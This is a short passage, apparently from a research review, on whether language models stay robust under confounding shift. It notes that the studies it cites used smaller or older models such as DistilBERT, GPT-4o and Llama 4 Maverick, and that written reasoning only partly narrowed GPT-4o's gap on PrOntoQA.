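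None of these studies measures confounding shift in a current frontier model. Grunenwald and colleagues fully reversed a natural association between gender and profession in a collection of biographies, but they used DistilBERT, a much smaller model. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick are well behind the current frontier, and Shaib and colleagues did not test models trained to reason before answering. Written reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's gap on PrOntoQA but did not close it. That result is too little evidence to say whether newer models are robust or fragile.
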